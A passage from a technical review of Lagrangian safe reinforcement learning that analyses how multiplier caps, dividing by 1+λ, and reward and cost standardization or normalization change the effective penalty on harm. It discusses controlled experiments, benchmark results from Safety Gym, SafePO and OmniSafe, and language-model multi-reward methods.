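Batches with almost no violations have the opposite problem, because dividing by a very small σ_C magnifies noise. Suppose the agent has stopped causing harm, and its cost advantages differ only because of prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.001. Centering alone would leave the errors at that size, but separate standardization enlarges them a thousandfold, so they vary as much as the standardized reward advantages. At λ = 1, the policy update would then respond to these errors as strongly as to reward. The problem fades as λ falls toward zero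 while the cost stays below the limit, but this may take many updates.

Standardizing costs within a group of eight responses is especially likely to magnify small differences. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, about 92% of groups contain no harmful response. When a learned model supplies the cost scores, the scores in those groups still differ slightly, such as −3.01 against −2.99, and standardizing gives them the same overall spread as scores from a group with both harmless and dangerous answers.

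The tiny constant that OmniSafe adds to its reward standard deviation would do almost nothing to limit this kind of noise. Rownak and colleagues divide by either the standard deviation or a much larger floor, whichever is greater, and the floor grows with the average size of the returns. If returns average 100 in size and the floor is 1% of that, a standard deviation of 0.01 produces standardized values of about 0.01 instead of 1. In code that standardizes reward and cost advantages separately, a floor on σ_C would also limit the effective multiplier as σ_C shrinks. A floor of 0.1 would cap it at 10λσ_R.

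### When λ can compensate

An uncapped λ can make up for a change of units as long as the code updates it from the original episode cost. λ keeps rising while the agent breaks the limit, so it eventually passes λ*σ_C/σ_R, however large, provided σ_C/σ_R stays bounded. Ding and colleagues do this by updating the policy with normalized advantages and the multiplier with the measured rate of violations. Because the limit applies to the original cost, the size of the harm still affects training. If each accident costs 1,000 and the limit is 1, λ rises until the agent averages no more than one accident in a thousand episodes.

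With plain gradient descent, the severity of an accident also affects how fast λ rises. Suppose an agent takes the shortcut at half of its 1,000 opportunities per episode and causes five accidents. With a limit of 1 and a step size of 0.1, λ gains 0.4 per update if each accident costs 1, so it takes 36 updates to pass 14.1. If each accident costs 1,000, λ gains about 500 in the first update. Adam largely removes this difference.

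How far λ must rise depends on the agent's current behavior and on rewards unrelated to the harm. The table shows the shortcut under separate standardization, first with no other source of reward and then with other rewards that keep σ_R at about 1.

| Share of opportunities at which the agent takes the shortcut | λ needed, no other rewards | λ needed, σ_R about 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5 | 0.50 |
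| 50% | 14.1 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 0.05 |

The effective multiplier needed is 5 in every row. With no other rewards, an agent that nearly always takes the shortcut has almost no variation in reward, so σ_R is tiny and λ must be very large. In a task with many other sources of reward, σ_R is much larger and a λ of 0.5 is enough. A designer who chose a cap on λ from one task's logs could easily set it far too low for another task.

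A cap on λ or a short run can keep λ from rising enough to compensate. With a cap of 20 and no other rewards, an agent that starts by taking the shortcut 99% of the time never receives a net push away from it, although the same cap would be high enough for an agent that starts at 50%. Without a cap, Adam with a step size of 0.035 would take about 400 updates of λ to reach 14.1 under a steady violation and about 2,840 to reach 99.5, so a run of 500 updates would be long enough to reach 14.1 but not 99.5.

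Compensation can also overshoot. Suppose λ has reached 99.5 and the agent with no other rewards cuts its use of the shortcut from 99% to 1%. The ratio σ_R/σ_C rises from about 0.05 to about 0.5, so the effective multiplier jumps from 5 to almost 50 with no change in λ. The agent becomes far more cautious than the limit requires, and λ has to fall to about 10 before the shortcut is worth taking again. If λ falls that far and the agent returns to the shortcut, accidents become more common, which lowers the effective multiplier and makes the shortcut even more attractive. Standardizing can therefore add to the oscillations that λ already causes, although real tasks usually have other rewards and an entropy bonus that soften these swings.

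### Normalization in environment wrappers

Code can also rescale rewards and costs before it computes advantages. OmniSafe has separate wrappers that normalize rewards and costs. Gymnasium, a widely used toolkit for RL environments, has a wrapper that scales rewards to keep the spread of their moving average roughly constant. These wrappers use running statistics instead of statistics from the current batch. Gymnasium updates a running mean, variance and count with each new set of values.

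If a wrapper divides rewards by k_R and costs by k_C, and nothing else rescales them, the effective multiplier is λk_R/k_C. This has the same form as λσ_R/σ_C, but k_R and k_C change more slowly as training goes on. After 10 million steps, the next 20,000 steps contribute about 0.2% of a running average that weights every step equally.

A slowly changing divisor depends on the agent's past behavior. Suppose an agent causes harm in 30% of its first million steps and in 0.1% of the next nine million, and each harm has a cost of 1. The standard deviation is then about 0.17 over all costs so far and about 0.03 over the latest batch. A harm counts as 5.8 after division by the running value and as 31.6 after standardizing within the batch. The running divisor magnifies noise less, but it gives the agent a lighter penalty per harm because it was dangerous earlier.

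Standardizing the advantages cancels any earlier scaling by a wrapper. If the wrapper divides all costs by 10, the cost advantages and σ_C both shrink by a factor of 10, so their ratio stays the same. Under separate standardization, the effective multiplier in original units is therefore still λσ_R/σ_C, as long as the wrappers' divisors stay constant within the batch. OmniSafe standardizes the reward advantages but only centers the cost advantages, so only the reward wrapper's divisor cancels. The cost wrapper's divisor, k_C, remains, and the effective multiplier becomes λσ_R/k_C.

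The most serious mistake is to update λ from normalized costs while leaving the limit in the original units. With k_C = 0.1, a limit of 25 on the normalized cost is a limit of 2.5 on the original cost, which is ten times stricter than the designer intended. With k_C = 10, the same limit allows an original cost of 250.

The limit also moves if the divisor follows the agent's behavior. Suppose a harm of size S occurs in a share p of the T steps in an episode, and k_C is the standard deviation of these costs. The normalized episode cost is

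TpS / (S√(p(1−p))) = T√(p/(1−p)).

S also cancels from the constraint. In a 1,000-step episode, the normalized cost meets a limit of 25 only when p is at most about 0.0006, or 0.6 harmful steps per episode. If each harmful step costs 1, the designer meant to allow 25 of them. If each harmful step is instead a crash that costs 100 and the limit is 250, the designer meant to allow at most 2.5 crashes per episode, but normalizing the cost allows about 59. Removing the cap on λ cannot correct this, because the code stops raising λ once the normalized cost is within the limit.

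A wrapper that also subtracts the running mean can disable the constraint. If the agent keeps behaving as it has in the past, its normalized costs average zero, which is below any positive limit. λ would then fall to zero even if the agent crashed a hundred times in every episode.

The simplest fix is to update λ from the original cost, as OmniSafe does when a wrapper has stored it. If only the scaled cost is available, dividing d by k_C before each comparison restores the intended limit, and the scaling then affects only how fast λ changes. Users who turn on cost normalization in SafePO should check which version of the cost is used to update λ.

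## Controlled experiments that vary caps, scales and normalization

The mathematics shows that a low multiplier cap or a change of units can still leave harmful behavior worthwhile for the agent, but not how often this happens with the rewards and costs of actual tasks. Measuring that requires training runs that differ in only one setting. Several studies vary the reward scale, the cap or the multiplier itself in this way, but none of those described below isolates the effect of dividing by 1+λ.

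### Multiplying the rewards

Stooke and colleagues tested reward scales mainly on PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. The cost limit was 25. They multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10 and left the settings of the multiplier controller alone. They ran each reward scale in two versions, one with the ordinary combined signal and one that multiplied the cost gradient by

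β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖,

which is the size of the reward gradient divided by the size of the cost gradient. With this weighting, the effective multiplier is λβ instead of λ.

Without β, the agents learned very differently at the three reward scales. The required multiplier grows in proportion to the rewards, so λ had to rise ten times as high with each tenfold increase, and at the largest scale it was still rising when training ended. With β, the curves nearly coincided across the hundredfold range. Runs with the traditional multiplier update, on PointGoal1 and on a harder task with a four-legged robot, gave a similar result. In those runs, without β, a multiplier step size of 0.1 with rewards multiplied by 10 produced the same dynamics as a step size of 0.001 with rewards multiplied by 0.1. Stooke and colleagues report these results only as curves, without a table of final returns and costs,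 and do not say how many runs each curve represents.

The weighting works because, if the limit is what holds the reward down, the reward gradient equals λ* times the cost gradient at the best policy within the limit. The ratio of their sizes, β, is therefore λ*, and the λ in the code settles at 1. In the example with J_R = 10p and J_C = 2p, the gradients are 10 and 2, so β is 5 and a λ of 1 gives the required effective multiplier of 5. A cap of 2 would then allow twice the required multiplier at any reward scale. In training, β is computed from noisy gradient estimates and from policies that are not yet optimal, so a cap of 2 could still be too low at times.

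The weighting also removes cost severity from the policy update. Multiplying every cost by 1,000 multiplies the cost gradient by 1,000 and divides β by 1,000, so the two changes cancel. The scale also cancels when code standardizes cost advantages separately. Stooke and colleagues scaled only the rewards, so they did not test the effect of more severe accidents. Their controller still receives the unweighted cost, so severity could affect training through λ.

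This experiment varies the relative scale of reward and cost. It is closer to separate standardization than to the other two code steps, but it rescales whole gradients rather than the advantages in a batch. Stooke and colleagues mention that running normalization of rewards and costs is an alternative worth investigating, but they don't test it. They also tried a version of β based on how far the policy would move if it trained on reward alone or on cost alone, which worked too, though the curves matched less closely. No run had a cap, and every run divided by 1+λ, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of either.

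### Capping the multiplier

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) ran the most direct test of a multiplier cap in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, the paper that introduced FOCOPS. They trained six simulated robots to move forward, with speed as the cost and a limit of half the cost that an ordinary PPO agent reached after a million samples. They tested FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian with caps of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 and with no cap, running each for one million samples. The main results use ten random seeds per task, but the paper doesn't give the number for the cap test.

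The table shows the averages over the six robots, as fractions of what unconstrained PPO achieved.

| Cap on λ | FOCOPS reward | FOCOPS cost | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost | TRPO-Lagrangian reward | TRPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
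| 5 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the three algorithms is especially sensitive to the cap. They report that removing it from FOCOPS caused an average loss of 0.3% compared with their preferred cap of 2. Their conclusion fits the averages for caps of 2 and above. At a cap of 1, however, FOCOPS broke the limit by a wide margin in two tasks, which the averages don't show.

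| Robot | FOCOPS, cap of 1: reward, cost | FOCOPS, cap of 2: reward, cost | FOCOPS, no cap: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.45, 0.61 | 0.42, 0.47 | 0.41, 0.47 |
| Swimmer | 0.40, 0.62 | 0.35, 0.51 | 0.35, 0.47 |
| Ant | 0.83, 0.55 | 0.83, 0.55 | 0.82, 0.55 |
| Hopper | 1.00, 0.51 | 1.01, 0.50 | 1.01, 0.50 |
| Humanoid | 0.87, 0.52 | 0.87, 0.52 | 0.83, 0.53 |
| Walker2d | 0.88, 0.50 | 0.87, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.50 |

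With a cap of 1, agents on HalfCheetah and Swimmer incurred about 30% more cost than without a cap and earned about 10% and 14% more reward, respectively. The theory predicts this when the cap is below the required multiplier, because the penalty can no longer rise enough to outweigh the extra reward. TRPO-Lagrangian shows the same pattern on HalfCheetah, where a cap of 1 raised the cost from 0.51 to 0.68 and the reward from 0.48 to 0.70.

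The uncapped run is a better reference point here than the nominal limit of 0.50. Ant's cost is 0.54 or 0.55 at every cap and 0.55 without one, but in the main results FOCOPS finished Ant at 102.75, just under the limit of 103.12. So 0.55 probably corresponds to the limit for that robot, perhaps because the unconstrained agent used for scaling was slightly slower than the one used to set the limit.

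The structure of the rewards may explain why HalfCheetah and Swimmer were the exceptions. In the standard versions of these two tasks, the reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for motor effort. An extra unit of speed adds about one unit to both the reward and the cost, so λ* should be close to 1. Zhang and colleagues also standardize the advantages over each batch, which barely changes their relative scale when reward and cost vary together and by similar amounts. At λ = 1 the two advantages nearly cancel, so training does little to slow the robot. The other four robots also receive a bonus for staying upright, which can make reward advantages vary more than cost advantages. A λ of 1 after standardization would then correspond to a λ above 1 in the original units. Nobody measured the standard deviations of the advantages, so this explanation is a guess.

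Capping the multiplier raised PPO-Lagrangian's average reward from 0.55 with no cap to 0.62 with a cap of 10 and 0.66 with a cap of 1, while the average cost barely changed. Without a cap, the multiplier may have climbed during early violations and stayed too high afterwards. Costs on HalfCheetah and Humanoid were lower in the uncapped runs, which suggests excessive caution. Another possible explanation is unstable updates, since the PPO-Lagrangian objective that Zhang and colleagues print is not divided by 1+λ. In that case, the cap helped keep updates stable, as the division does in OmniSafe, SafePO and FSRL. FOCOPS has no such division either, but its update keeps each new policy close to the old one, and it performed almost as well without the cap.

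The Humanoid results weaken the case against uncapped PPO-Lagrangian. On that task, it scored a reward of 0.73 and a cost of 0.52 at all five caps from 1 to 10, but 0.55 and 0.47 with no cap. The identical capped results suggest that λ never rose above 1 in those runs, in which case removing the cap should have made no difference. Different random seeds could explain the gap. Humanoid accounts for nearly half of the drop in average reward between a cap of 10 and no cap, so capping may help less than the averages suggest.

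TRPO-Lagrangian's result on Swimmer was the opposite of the HalfCheetah result. Removing the cap of 2 raised its cost from 0.53 to 0.78 and slightly lowered its reward, from 0.33 to 0.30. If the agent had been trading safety for reward, its reward would not have fallen while its cost rose, so poor training is a more likely cause than a weak penalty. Dividing by 1+λ could not have helped, because TRPO cancels the division exactly.

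Zhang and colleagues tuned the cap separately for each algorithm in their main comparison, choosing 1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 2 for TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. FSRL's FOCOPS agent also defaults to a maximum of 2. These caps apply to standardized advantages, so they carry over to another task only if the ratio between the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages is similar. In additional runs with ten seeds, FOCOPS also approximately met limits of 25% and 75% of the unconstrained cost. A stricter limit usually needs a larger multiplier, so the result at 25% is weak evidence that the chosen cap was not too low, if those runs kept it.

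### A related test of signal size

The same paper varies another setting that bears on the division by 1+λ. FOCOPS divides the combined advantage by a constant called the temperature, T, and balances the result against a term that holds the policy near its previous version. The signal is therefore

(A_R − λA_C)/T.

Like 1+λ, T changes the size of the signal and leaves the weight of cost relative to reward unchanged.

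Zhang and colleagues tried ten temperatures from 0.1 to 5. The average cost stayed between 0.50 and 0.51. The average reward was 0.53 at T = 0.1, reached 0.73 at T = 1.5 and T = 2, and fell to 0.63 at T = 5. Scaling the signal over a fiftyfold range thus affected how well the robots learned to move but had almost no effect on whether they obeyed the speed limit.

This agrees with the analysis of the division, but the evidence is indirect. T stays constant during a run, while 1+λ changes with the multiplier. The term that holds the policy back is defined relative to the previous round's policy, so it cannot restrain the agent permanently as an entropy bonus can. T also spanned a much wider range than 1+λ would have here, since 1+λ could not have exceeded 3 if the cap stayed at 2, as it seems to have done.

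### Fixed and learned multipliers

A cap that suits six speed-limit tasks may not suit others. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) mapped the effect of the multiplier on four navigation tasks for a simple robot (Circle1, Goal1, Button1 and Push1). In the October 2025 version (revised in March 2026), they trained PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe with 25 fixed multipliers per task. Each setting had ten seeds and ten million steps, making 1,000 runs in total. They defined λ* as the fixed multiplier at which the average cost over the last 5% of training crossed the limit of 25.

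They plot the values of λ* rather than listing them, but λ* clearly rises from Circle1 to Goal1 to Button1, then drops for Push1, which they rank as the most complex of the four. The highest multiplier they tried, which gives a rough idea of the spread, was 2 on Circle1, 3 on Push1, 7.5 on Goal1 and 8 on Button1. Total return does not predict λ*, which depends on how much reward the agent gains per unit of cost. Circle1 had by far the highest returns, at about 47, but needed a smaller multiplier than Goal1, with returns near 19, or Button1, with returns near 5.

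The sweep also tests caps that are too low. If λ climbs to a cap below λ* and stays there, the agent trains on the same signal as one with a fixed multiplier of that size. The runs with fixed multipliers below λ* therefore show roughly where such a capped run would end, which is above the cost limit in all four tasks. Above λ*, a cap differs from a fixed multiplier because a learned multiplier can decrease after reaching its cap. A fixed multiplier that high penalizes the agent even when it is well within the limit, and returns fell accordingly.

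A single cap for all four tasks would thus have to exceed the λ* of Button1. It would be higher than the other three tasks need, which in theory does little harm to the final policy, though λ could overshoot further before it recovers. A programmer who tuned the cap on Circle1 alone could easily choose one that is too low for Button1. The risk is greater because Spoor and colleagues found an almost linear relationship between return and cost. In the linear example, a cap even slightly below λ* leaves no reason to limit the risky action, whereas diminishing returns to risk would keep the violation small.

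Spoor and colleagues did not use the β weighting in that version, but suggested that λ* might vary less between tasks if they did. The gradient argument gives a reason to expect this, since the weighting moves the λ in the code toward 1 on every task. OmniSafe's standardization does not have the same effect. If it was on, the effective multiplier in these runs was λσ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of the reward advantages in the batch. Their reported λ* is then in OmniSafe's units, and the effective penalty changed as the agent learned even when λ was fixed.

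Spoor and colleagues found that the ordinary multiplier update matched the return of the best fixed multiplier on Circle1 and Goal1 and exceeded it on Button1 and Push1, at about the same final cost. They attribute the advantage to the order of learning. A learned λ starts near zero, so the agent first learns to earn reward and later learns to avoid harm, while a fixed λ* makes it cautious from the first step. Their settings are consistent with this explanation, since with Adam and a step size of 0.035, λ needs about 229 of the 500 updates in a run to reach 8, even under a steady violation. But the advantage could also arise because a learned λ can adjust when σ_R changes and a fixed one cannot, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

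The late start leads to more harm in early training. Spoor and colleagues accept this because they regard Lagrangian methods as a way to reach the limit eventually, and they suggest that users deploy the best policy found during training. This reasoning is sound in simulation, but it would be a poor justification for training a robot among people.

They also compared the ordinary update with a PID controller in longer runs, using six seeds. The table shows the best return within the limit and how often the agent broke the limit after first reaching it.

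| Task | Best return: ordinary update | Best return: PID | Time over limit: ordinary update | Time over limit: PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 18.76 | None | 47.3% | Never reached the limit |
| Button1 | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The PID controller seems to have failed on Goal1 because its multiplier rose too slowly. Both of its active coefficients were 0.0001, so if the cost stayed 25 above the limit, λ would gain only 0.0025 per update. At 20,000 steps per update, λ would take about 8 million steps to reach 1 and about 40 million to reach 5. The ordinary update, using Adam with a step size of 0.035, would reach 5 in under 3 million steps. Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of coefficients and conclude that PID control needs careful tuning. If a small step size leaves λ far below λ* at the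 end of training, the effect on the agent is much the same as if a cap had held it there. Their settings list a maximum penalty of 100 for the controller, but λ could hardly have come near it at this rate.

OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian includes the division by 1+λ, but these runs cannot show its effect because it was present for both fixed and learned multipliers. Spoor and colleagues also set the entropy bonus to zero. This bonus is the usual term through which the division can make the cost limit unreachable, so their successes are not evidence about runs that include one. The sweep does measure the required multiplier and how much it differs between tasks.

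### Language models with several rewards

Girgis and colleagues study language models with learned constraints, and *GDPO* (2026) studies language models with several rewards and no constraint. Both start from GRPO and recommend standardizing each score separately before adding the scores, and both criticize standardizing the sum instead. They give different reasons and measure success differently.

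*GDPO* argues that standardizing the sum of the rewards erases distinctions between responses. Suppose a model produces two responses and can earn 1 point for the right format and 1 point for a correct answer. If one response earns nothing and the other earns 1 point, the standardized totals are −1 and +1. The totals are the same if the other response earns both points, so training reinforces it no more strongly than a response that earned only one. Standardizing each reward separately before adding them gives the better response +1 in the first case and +2 in the second. *GDPO* then standardizes the results over the whole batch, which keeps the signal from growing as designers add rewards. This step divides everything in the batch by the same number, so it does not change the balance between rewards.

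*GDPO* tests this on tasks including tool calling, where a language model writes commands for other software. It reports better progress than GRPO on both format and correctness, with correctness still improving late in training. The experiments measure how high several rewards can rise together. They set no limit that the model must respect, and no multiplier adjusts if one component has too little influence.

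*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, gives a related reason for adopting *GDPO*. If code adds the rewards before normalizing them, a component that varies widely can dominate the total even when the designer meant the others to count. This worry is sensible when the reward scales are arbitrary, but a penalty for severe harm varies widely for good reason, because a designer who scores a disaster at 1,000 wants it to dominate.

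*BalCapRL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to describe images, proves that two responses with the same weighted total can receive different advantages when the terms are standardized separately. It counts this as a benefit because the update retains more information about the trade-offs. Under a constraint, it can be a drawback because training is supposed to maximize the weighted total, r − λc.

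Take three responses at λ = 1.

| Response | Reward r | Cost c | r − c | Advantage after separate standardization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful but useful | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.52 |
| Harmless and fairly useful | 5 | 0 | 5 | +0.71 |

The harmful response and the refusal have equal totals, but training discourages the refusal more. Raising the harmful response's cost from 10 to 1,000 would lower its total to −990 but leave its advantage at −0.19, because standardization removes the scale of the cost. At either cost, training would discourage the harmful response more than the refusal only if λ exceeded about 1.15. A learned multiplier without a cap can exceed that value. With a fixed weight of 1 or a cap of 1, training would still discourage the refusal more, however severe the harm.

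Girgis and colleagues use learned multipliers and report that these are more stable in practice with separate standardization. Their costs record only whether a violation occurred, so the finding is evidence for separate standardization when the constraint is a maximum rate of violations. It does not extend to costs that measure how severe a violation is.

Their comparison also comes close to testing the division by 1+λ, because standardizing the sum has nearly the same effect of shrinking the weight on reward as λ grows. Girgis and colleagues regard the weight's dependence on λ as a flaw, whereas Stooke and colleagues deliberately introduced a nearly identical dependence to steady the updates. The comparison doesn't show which view is right, because changing the order of standardization changes both the effective multiplier and the size of the signal.

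### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the same agent trained with and without the division by 1+λ, or centered cost advantages with standardized ones. Both comparisons would be easy to set up. FSRL already has a switch that turns the division off. OmniSafe only centers the cost advantages, so a programmer would need to add one division by the standard deviation.

To test the division, the experiments should include runs with and without it, under both Adam and plain gradient descent, and with and without an entropy bonus. This gives eight settings, or 80 runs per task with ten seeds. If the analysis is right, the division will barely affect the final cost when there is no bonus, and will slow learning mainly under plain gradient descent. With a bonus of 0.01 and rare accidents, runs with the division could stay above the limit while λ keeps rising, and runs without it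 could meet the limit.

The test of standardization should vary the cost of an accident, for example 1, 10 and 100, and multiply the limit by the same factor, so that the permitted number of accidents and the best policy stay the same. Each cost scale would run with centered and with standardized cost advantages, and with and without a cap. Without a cap, all versions should meet the limit if training is long enough. With a cap, the centered version should meet the limit once the cost per accident is high enough, because λ* falls as that cost rises. Under separate standardization, the cost per accident should not affect whether the capped version meets the limit. These twelve settings would take 120 runs per task with ten seeds, so the two tests together would need fewer runs per task than the 250 in the sweep by Spoor and colleagues.

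Besides λ, the logs should include the episode costs before any rescaling, and σ_R and σ_C at every update so that readers can convert λ to the original units. Stooke and colleagues measure safety during training by summing all cost above the limit over the whole run. This sum would show whether a version that meets the limit in the end caused more harm earlier in training.

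## Benchmark results, training logs and user reports

If a multiplier cap is too low, cost should stay above the limit, reward should stay higher than a safe policy could earn, and λ should stay at its maximum. Published benchmarks usually report only reward and cost, because researchers run them to rank algorithms. These scores can make it more or less plausible that the cap is too low, but confirming it requires the training logs.

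### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the 18 Safety Gym tasks that have constraints, with three random seeds per task and a cost limit of 25. They compared it with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update instead of adjusting a stored λ. To average over tasks, they divided each return by the return of ordinary PPO on the same task. They normalized violations as

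max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C of PPO − d),

with a tiny minimum for the denominator to prevent division by zero. A score of 0 means that the agent met the limit, and a score of 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. If PPO had a cost of 125 on some task, a violation of 0.026 would be a cost of 27.6, and a violation of 0.593 would be a cost of 84.3.

| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian violation | CPO return | CPO violation |
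|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| Point (simple robot) | 0.348 | 0.054 | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car (wheeled robot) | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo (four-legged robot) | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

A run below the limit scores 0, not a negative number, so it cannot offset a run above the limit. The average over 54 runs is 0.026, so the scores total about 1.4. At most one run can have exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did, and at most 14 can have exceeded it by a tenth of that amount or more.

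This is evidence against a low cap in the 2019 code. In the linear example, where each unit of cost brings 5 units of reward, an agent with a cap of 2 behaves exactly like an unconstrained one, so its normalized violation is 1. If that had happened on one of the 18 tasks, the average would have been at least 0.056. The low return is also evidence against a low cap, since a weak penalty would have let the agents keep more of PPO's reward. But the scores cannot rule out a cap that was high enough for these tasks.

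The Doggo results add little evidence because PPO-Lagrangian earned no return, and Ray and colleagues report that constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe locomotion. A robot that hardly moves can meet the limit whatever the cap on the multiplier. The Car results are better evidence because those agents earned 37% of PPO's return with almost no violation.

CPO gets high returns and large violations, much like an agent with a weak penalty. Ray and colleagues attribute these results to approximation errors in CPO, so this pattern does not prove that a multiplier is capped.

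### SafePO and OmniSafe

SafePO's developers tested their PPO-Lagrangian on 26 tasks with a cost limit of 25. They also ran OpenAI's 2019 code on some of the same tasks. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results, gives scores at the same limit after 10 million steps. The table shows PPO-Lagrangian's final cost, rounded to whole numbers, on five tasks common to all three sets of results.

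| Task | OpenAI's 2019 code | SafePO | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 17 | 12 | 56 |
| CarGoal1 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| PointButton1 | 24 | 33 | 21 |
| PointGoal1 | 19 | 38 | 26 |
| Swimmer (speed limit) | 30 | 28 | 28 |

Only OmniSafe's agents exceed the limit on CarButton1, and only SafePO's exceed it on PointButton1. Neither library caps λ by default in PPO-Lagrangian, so a cap is unlikely to explain these results. The libraries differ in how they scale advantages and in other ways, but the scores are not enough to tell whether those differences or chance produced the results.

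In SafePO's full results, PPO-Lagrangian finished above the cost limit on seven tasks: AntCircle1, RacecarButton1, RacecarCircle1, PointGoal1, PointPush1, PointButton1 and Swimmer. AntCircle1 most resembles what a weak penalty would produce. The agent kept 79% of PPO's reward at 2.56 times the permitted cost, and no other algorithm in the comparison had both higher reward and lower cost. The documented version doesn't cap λ, so λ may instead have risen too slowly, or the final measurement may have coincided with a peak in cost.

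OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian finished above the cost limit on six of the 14 tasks. On each of those six, another algorithm earned more reward at a lower cost.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: reward, cost | Better result: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.33, 55.5 | CPO: 0.82, 37.9 |
| CarButton2 | 0.76, 47.9 | FOCOPS: 1.14, 46.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.98, 41.2 | TRPO-Lagrangian: 4.64, 26.0 |
| PointButton2 | 0.93, 33.7 | TRPO-Lagrangian: 5.43, 25.1 |
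| Swimmer | 64.7, 28.0 | TRPO-Lagrangian: 81.2, 22.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 13.0, 25.8 | TRPO-Lagrangian: 18.5, 23.0 |

A policy with more reward and less cost has a higher value of J_R − λJ_C at every λ, including one limited by a cap. A low cap therefore cannot explain these results by itself, and training must also have failed to find the better policy. The individual comparisons are uncertain because PPO-Lagrangian's cost has a standard deviation larger than its mean on every task in the table except Swimmer, and the gap on CarButton2 is very small.

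Oscillation is a plausible cause of some of the violations. OmniSafe's *Case Study* reports large swings in PPO-Lagrangian's cost over 10 million steps and attributes them to the difficulty of choosing a starting value and a learning rate for λ. A PID controller markedly reduced the extremes. SafePO also reports pronounced oscillations in PPO-Lagrangian, although the algorithm's overall cost was relatively low. If an agent's cost swings between 10 and 40, a measurement at the end of training can be above or below the limit.

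### The report about CUP

GoodEureka reported that in a September 2025 run of SafePO's version of CUP on PointGoal1, λ quickly reached a limit of 0.2 and the agent behaved like plain PPO. The 0.2 figure comes only from this user's account, and no one was assigned to the issue.

The posted settings for λ match SafePO's documented example. With these settings, a steady violation makes Adam raise λ past 0.2 at the sixth update, after 120,000 steps of experience, or 1.2% of the run. λ would reach 0.2 this quickly for nearly any agent that starts out unsafe, so this is not a warning sign in itself. The cap matters only if λ stays there while the cost remains too high.

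Nor does 0.2 have the same meaning in CUP as in PPO-Lagrangian. CUP first improves the policy for reward and then corrects it for cost in a second stage. In the CUP source code from OmniSafe (2023), the second stage minimizes

λ · [(1 − γb)/(1 − γ)] · (cost term) + (KL divergence from the first stage's policy),

where γ is the discount factor and b is a smoothing setting for the advantages. There is no reward term, so λ weighs cost against moving away from the first stage's policy. With the common values γ = 0.99 and b = 0.95, the fraction in brackets is 5.95, which gives the cost term a weight of 1.19 at λ = 0.2.

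If the second stage ran to its optimum at λ = 0.2, it would multiply each action's probability by a factor proportional to exp(−1.19A_C). In the first stage, PPO's clipped objective stops rewarding further change once the odds of one action over another have risen by a factor of about 1.5. The second stage can reverse that change only if the two actions' cost advantages differ by at least 0.34 at λ = 0.2, or 0.034 at λ = 2. If SafePO's second stage has the same form and its cost advantages are in similar units, a cap of 0.2 could be too low to reverse such changes where each action adds only a little expected cost.

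GoodEureka also reports that the second stage stopped early, which could produce the same behavior even without the cap. OmniSafe's version measures the KL divergence after each pass over the data and ends the stage once the divergence exceeds a target. GoodEureka's settings allow 40 passes with a target of 0.02. If the stage ends after one or two passes, much of the correction for cost may never happen. Raising the cap might not help, because a larger λ moves the policy faster and can end the stage sooner.

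Benchmark results on the same task also weaken the case that CUP generally behaves like PPO. In the SafePO benchmark, CUP earned 46% of PPO's reward on PointGoal1, with a cost of about 18 compared with about 48 for PPO. In OmniSafe's results for the task, CUP had a reward of 14.4 and a cost of 19.0, compared with 25.4 and 55.7 for PPO. GoodEureka's single run, with seed 0, may have been unusual, or it may have used a different version of the code from the SafePO benchmark.

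CUP did much worse on CarButton2 in OmniSafe, with an average cost of 173.7. Its reward was only 1.5, compared with 21.4 for PPO. An agent with only a weak penalty would have earned more reward, so poor training is again a more likely explanation than a cap.

### Replaying the multiplier from logs

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used training logs to test a change to the multiplier directly. They added a danger signal to OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, rated rendered frames against phrases such as a car being about to crash. The average rating, v, entered the multiplier update, which used

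(J_C − d) + 0.01(v − 0.5)

in place of the usual excess cost. The multiplier had a floor at 0 and no upper limit.

They then recomputed λ from the logged costs and ratings of 189 runs, with and without the added danger signal. Their replay matched the logged λ to within 0.0000007, and removing the danger signal changed λ by at most 0.00036 in any run. In the hardest of their three driving settings, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6% to 19.4% with the full method, which also added a CLIP bonus to the reward. The replay shows that the danger signal's effect on λ cannot account for that improvement.

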